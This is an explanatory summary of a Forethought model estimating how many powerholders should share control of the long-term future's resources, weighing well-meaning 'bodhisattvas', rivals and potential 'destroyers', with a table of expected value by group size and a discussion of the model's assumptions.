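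The first part of the argument concerns rare people who would use most of their resources to do good and who have the right values. Forethought calls them bodhisattvas. Equally ambitious rivals want the same distant resources for incompatible purposes. Most other people, the easygoers, are content with a good life in this part of the universe and leave the rest cheap. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals then divide the distant resources equally, the future achieves

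B / (B + R)

of its possible value. With few powerholders, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, so each extra person is another chance to include one. Once there are many, adding more no longer changes the expected share.

Forethought also considers destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for example by starting a physical process that destroys the universe. It guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. The table uses Forethought's example, in which bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000, and shows the results with no destroyers and with one in 100,000.

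| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0 |

When Forethought averages over its whole range of guesses, the best number of powerholders in the case with destroyers is also about 10,000. It gives this result less weight because it thinks a single person is unlikely to be able to destroy so much. Its other arguments favour more powerholders, up to a point. As a group grows to about a million, it becomes more likely to fund moral public goods. A ruler surrounded by flatterers also benefits from equals who disagree, though most of that gain comes from the first 10 to 100 people. Up to about 10,000, extra people make it more likely that somebody will develop an unusual moral idea that others come to accept.

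These numbers depend heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is. Forethought puts the rate of bodhisattvas between one in four and one in a million. It also assumes that, according to the correct values, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and it leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. A small group that took power together would probably be much more alike than randomly chosen people. For these reasons, Forethought thinks the best number of people to share power is higher than its models suggest.

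The estimate is about what people do with the resources of space, not about matching schools or parks to local tastes. Ten thousand powerholders would be about one person in 800,000, so many towns would have none. The powerholders could decide the distant future and still leave those towns to govern themselves. The model stops at 10,000 mainly because of the danger of destroyers. A controller that reliably prevented anyone from using weapons capable of such destruction would remove that danger, and power over everything else could then be shared much more widely.
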